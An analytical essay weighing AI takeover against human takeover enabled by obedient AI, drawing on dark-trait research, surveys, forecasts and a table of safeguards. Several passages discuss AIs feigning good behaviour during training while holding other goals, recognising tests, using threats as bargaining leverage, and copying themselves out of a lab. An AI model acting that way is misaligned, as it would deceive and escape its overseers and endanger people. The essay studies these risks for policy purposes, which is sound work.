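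Althaus and Baumann describe such rulers using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the *dark tetrad*. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance, psychopathy combines boldness with a lack of empathy and guilt, and sadism is pleasure in others' pain. People with these traits may be overrepresented among leaders, partly because such people are often obsessed with power.

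*What is malevolence?* gathers evidence on how common malevolent traits are. In a survey of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, about 17 percent said they would want certain people to suffer, even if it meant joining them in hell. Candidates for German state parliaments scored at least half a point higher than German students on a five-point measure of dark traits. Both findings rely on self-reports. Few people who agree with an extreme statement would torture anyone, but the most dangerous people have good reason to lie on such a questionnaire.

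Personality may explain less of history than these portraits suggest. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and that political instability or extremist ideas may matter more than personality. Dark traits can also ruin a career, since impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to go to prison. AI could make these traits less of an obstacle, because a plotter with obedient machines would need fewer people to like or trust him.

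A ruler who takes no pleasure in pain may still inflict it out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800, including the Holocaust and the Taiping Rebellion in China. It also reports a survey of adults in six countries on support for endless punishment. Some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

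The results come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents, the online samples did not represent whole countries, and people answer strange hypothetical questions carelessly. But even if the true figure were one in a hundred, that would be tens of millions of people. With an obedient superintelligence, one of them might be able to build a hell, which none of them can do today.

Davidson hopes that a tyrant might become less cruel once he was secure, since much cruelty is a means of getting or keeping power. Stalin's record is discouraging, because the worst of his terror came in 1937 and 1938, although he had defeated his main rivals by 1929. But he may never have felt secure, and a ruler with a robot army would have less to fear.

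An AI could also cause suffering on purpose without enjoying it. Threatening to hurt people could help it bargain with them, or with another AI that cared about them. Althaus and Baumann worry that AIs might inherit people's readiness to make and carry out such threats. Still, an AI would usually have no reason to keep hurting people after the dispute was over, unlike a sadist or a fanatic who thinks the victims deserve it.

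### What a human ruler would probably keep

Critics of Davidson's essay pointed to extinction as the strongest argument that AI rule would be worse. One reader wrote that almost no capable human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI that departs from its developers' intentions could have a goal incompatible with human survival. In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, another reader quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average across the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years.

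Most of what people want beyond food and shelter, such as love, admiration or submission, involves other people, so a tyrant would probably keep some subjects alive. But a reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* doubted that this would protect many of them. Hitler had to get along with his inner circle because he needed their help. The reader argued that he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with machines he liked better. AI companions could become funnier, more attractive and more loyal than any person, and a ruler who cared only about his own satisfaction might prefer them.

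If a human ruler left even a small population alive, its descendants might one day live in a better society, which would be impossible after extinction. Several readers also thought human rule would be easier to recover from, because a person can die or change their mind. That advantage would shrink if the ruler used AI to stop his own ageing and make his policies permanent, and he would have good reason to do both.

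Davidson gives more weight to competence. He thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make enormous mistakes, such as issuing a threat he then had to carry out, or failing to control an invention that lets a small group destroy civilisation. An AI able to seize the world would have to be clever enough to avoid most such errors, but he notes that a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them just as well. And competence helps the ruler's subjects only if the ruler wants something tolerable, since an incompetent tyrant may give people a better chance to escape.

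Davidson ends by saying he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. If it is hard, an AI's good behavior early in training is weak evidence of its later goals, and a takeover is more likely to come from a system with very bad goals. Hubinger expected developers to move from rating answers to rewarding results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Developers have since largely made that move.

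Another reader pointed out that a clever enough AI would behave well during training whatever its goal, so training could not distinguish kind systems from ones that were waiting to pursue other goals. Someone replied that if an AI stays kind in every situation anyone can devise, calling its kindness a pretence explains nothing. Researchers could in principle convince a model that it had taken over the world and watch what it did. But recent models often recognise tests, and this one would reveal little if the model knew the takeover was fake.

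This disagreement matters more to the comparison than the evidence about dictators does. Davidson's case is persuasive if the AI absorbed most of its makers' values and failed only to accept limits. It is much weaker if the AI's goals came mainly from automatic scoring, because such a ruler, though not very cruel, would have little reason to keep anyone alive.

### Forecasts that cover both risks

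Few surveys ask about both takeover by AI and takeover by people using AI. The clearest exception is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which 59 people answered in February 2026 before a meeting on threats to humanity's survival. Forty-three of them (73 percent) wanted people working on such threats to put more resources into the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover. The negative average came mostly from people who expected advanced AI after 2032.

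The question was about extra resources, so the answers don't show that respondents thought human takeover would be worse or more likely than AI takeover. They might have wanted more work on preventing human takeover only because it had received so little. The organisers had also recommended memos that stressed the danger of human takeover, and one critic complained that they had polled an echo chamber. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100 was 25 percent, but the question did not separate the possible causes.

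Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public about related dangers between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The same experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

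These figures do not show that human takeover is more than twice as likely as AI takeover, because a country can become authoritarian under rulers whom a coup could still remove, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe without taking power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* also found that respondents' main concerns included democratic backsliding and AI laboratories gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

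### The cost of obedience

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a tradeoff in which efforts to prevent one kind of takeover can make the other more likely. A misaligned AI might take control for itself, but a would-be dictator also cannot carry out a long plan with a machine that keeps pursuing its own goals. Making AI obedient therefore removes an obstacle to human takeover.

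Suppose an elected president's AI has learned to want what the president wanted when he took office, which included fair elections. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this *static* alignment. If the president later decides to cancel the next election, the AI will refuse to help. But if he realises that one of his farming policies is causing a famine, the AI may also refuse to drop that policy. Under *dynamic* alignment, the AI's goals change whenever the president's do, so it will drop the policy but also cancel the election.

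Corrigibility creates the same difficulty, because people who can correct a machine's goals can also give it worse ones. An AI could bring both dangers if it obeyed well enough to help someone build a terrible weapon but not well enough to stay under control.

In principle, developers might avoid this conflict by aligning an AI with everyone whose interests matter, leaving nobody for it to oppress. In practice, the techniques that make a model considerate can make it ruthless if someone else uses them. An ordinary user can only try to trick the model with requests, whereas its developers can retrain it or alter its internal workings directly. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which introduced a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

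Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that rules and institutions are less likely than technical methods to raise one risk while lowering the other. The table applies their reasoning to safeguards that they and others have proposed.

| Safeguard | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the race to build advanced AI | Lower | Lower |
| Independent safety assessments | Lower | Lower |
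| Protecting models from theft | Lower | Lower, except from insiders |
| Screening leaders for dark traits | Slightly lower | Lower |
| Making AI more obedient | Lower | Higher |
| Releasing models for anyone to run | Probably higher | Lower for a monopoly, higher for misuse by others |
| Merging rival projects into one | Probably lower | Higher |

A slower race would give developers more time to test their systems, and courts and parliaments more time to react. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States may be able to slow down without letting China take the lead. But if governments slow the race by stopping everyone except one official project, they create the monopoly that a human takeover needs.

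Releasing a model publicly lets independent researchers study it and prevents a few people from keeping it to themselves, but it also lets anyone strip out the safety training. Better security stops thieves and could make it harder for an AI to copy itself out of the laboratory. But it does nothing about the executives who already have access, and it may increase their advantage by shutting out everyone else.

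Althaus and Baumann would like to keep malevolent people out of such positions with personality tests that nobody can cheat. This could also reduce the risk of AI takeover, because malevolent people tend to take more risks and might ignore warning signs. No such test exists yet, and a government could abuse one. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents as mentally ill, and a ruler who controlled the test could similarly use it to disqualify his opponents.

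Developers can also try to avoid the tradeoff by training an AI to refuse some orders, such as orders to help with a coup, while still letting people switch it off or retrain it. This would stop a general who could use the model but not retrain it. The head of the company that made it, however, could have the refusal trained away, unless retraining also needed the approval of people he could not dismiss.

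Those people would have to be in place early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some protections, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if work on them starts before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. A company or government that already had the power of a superintelligence would have little reason to agree to share it.
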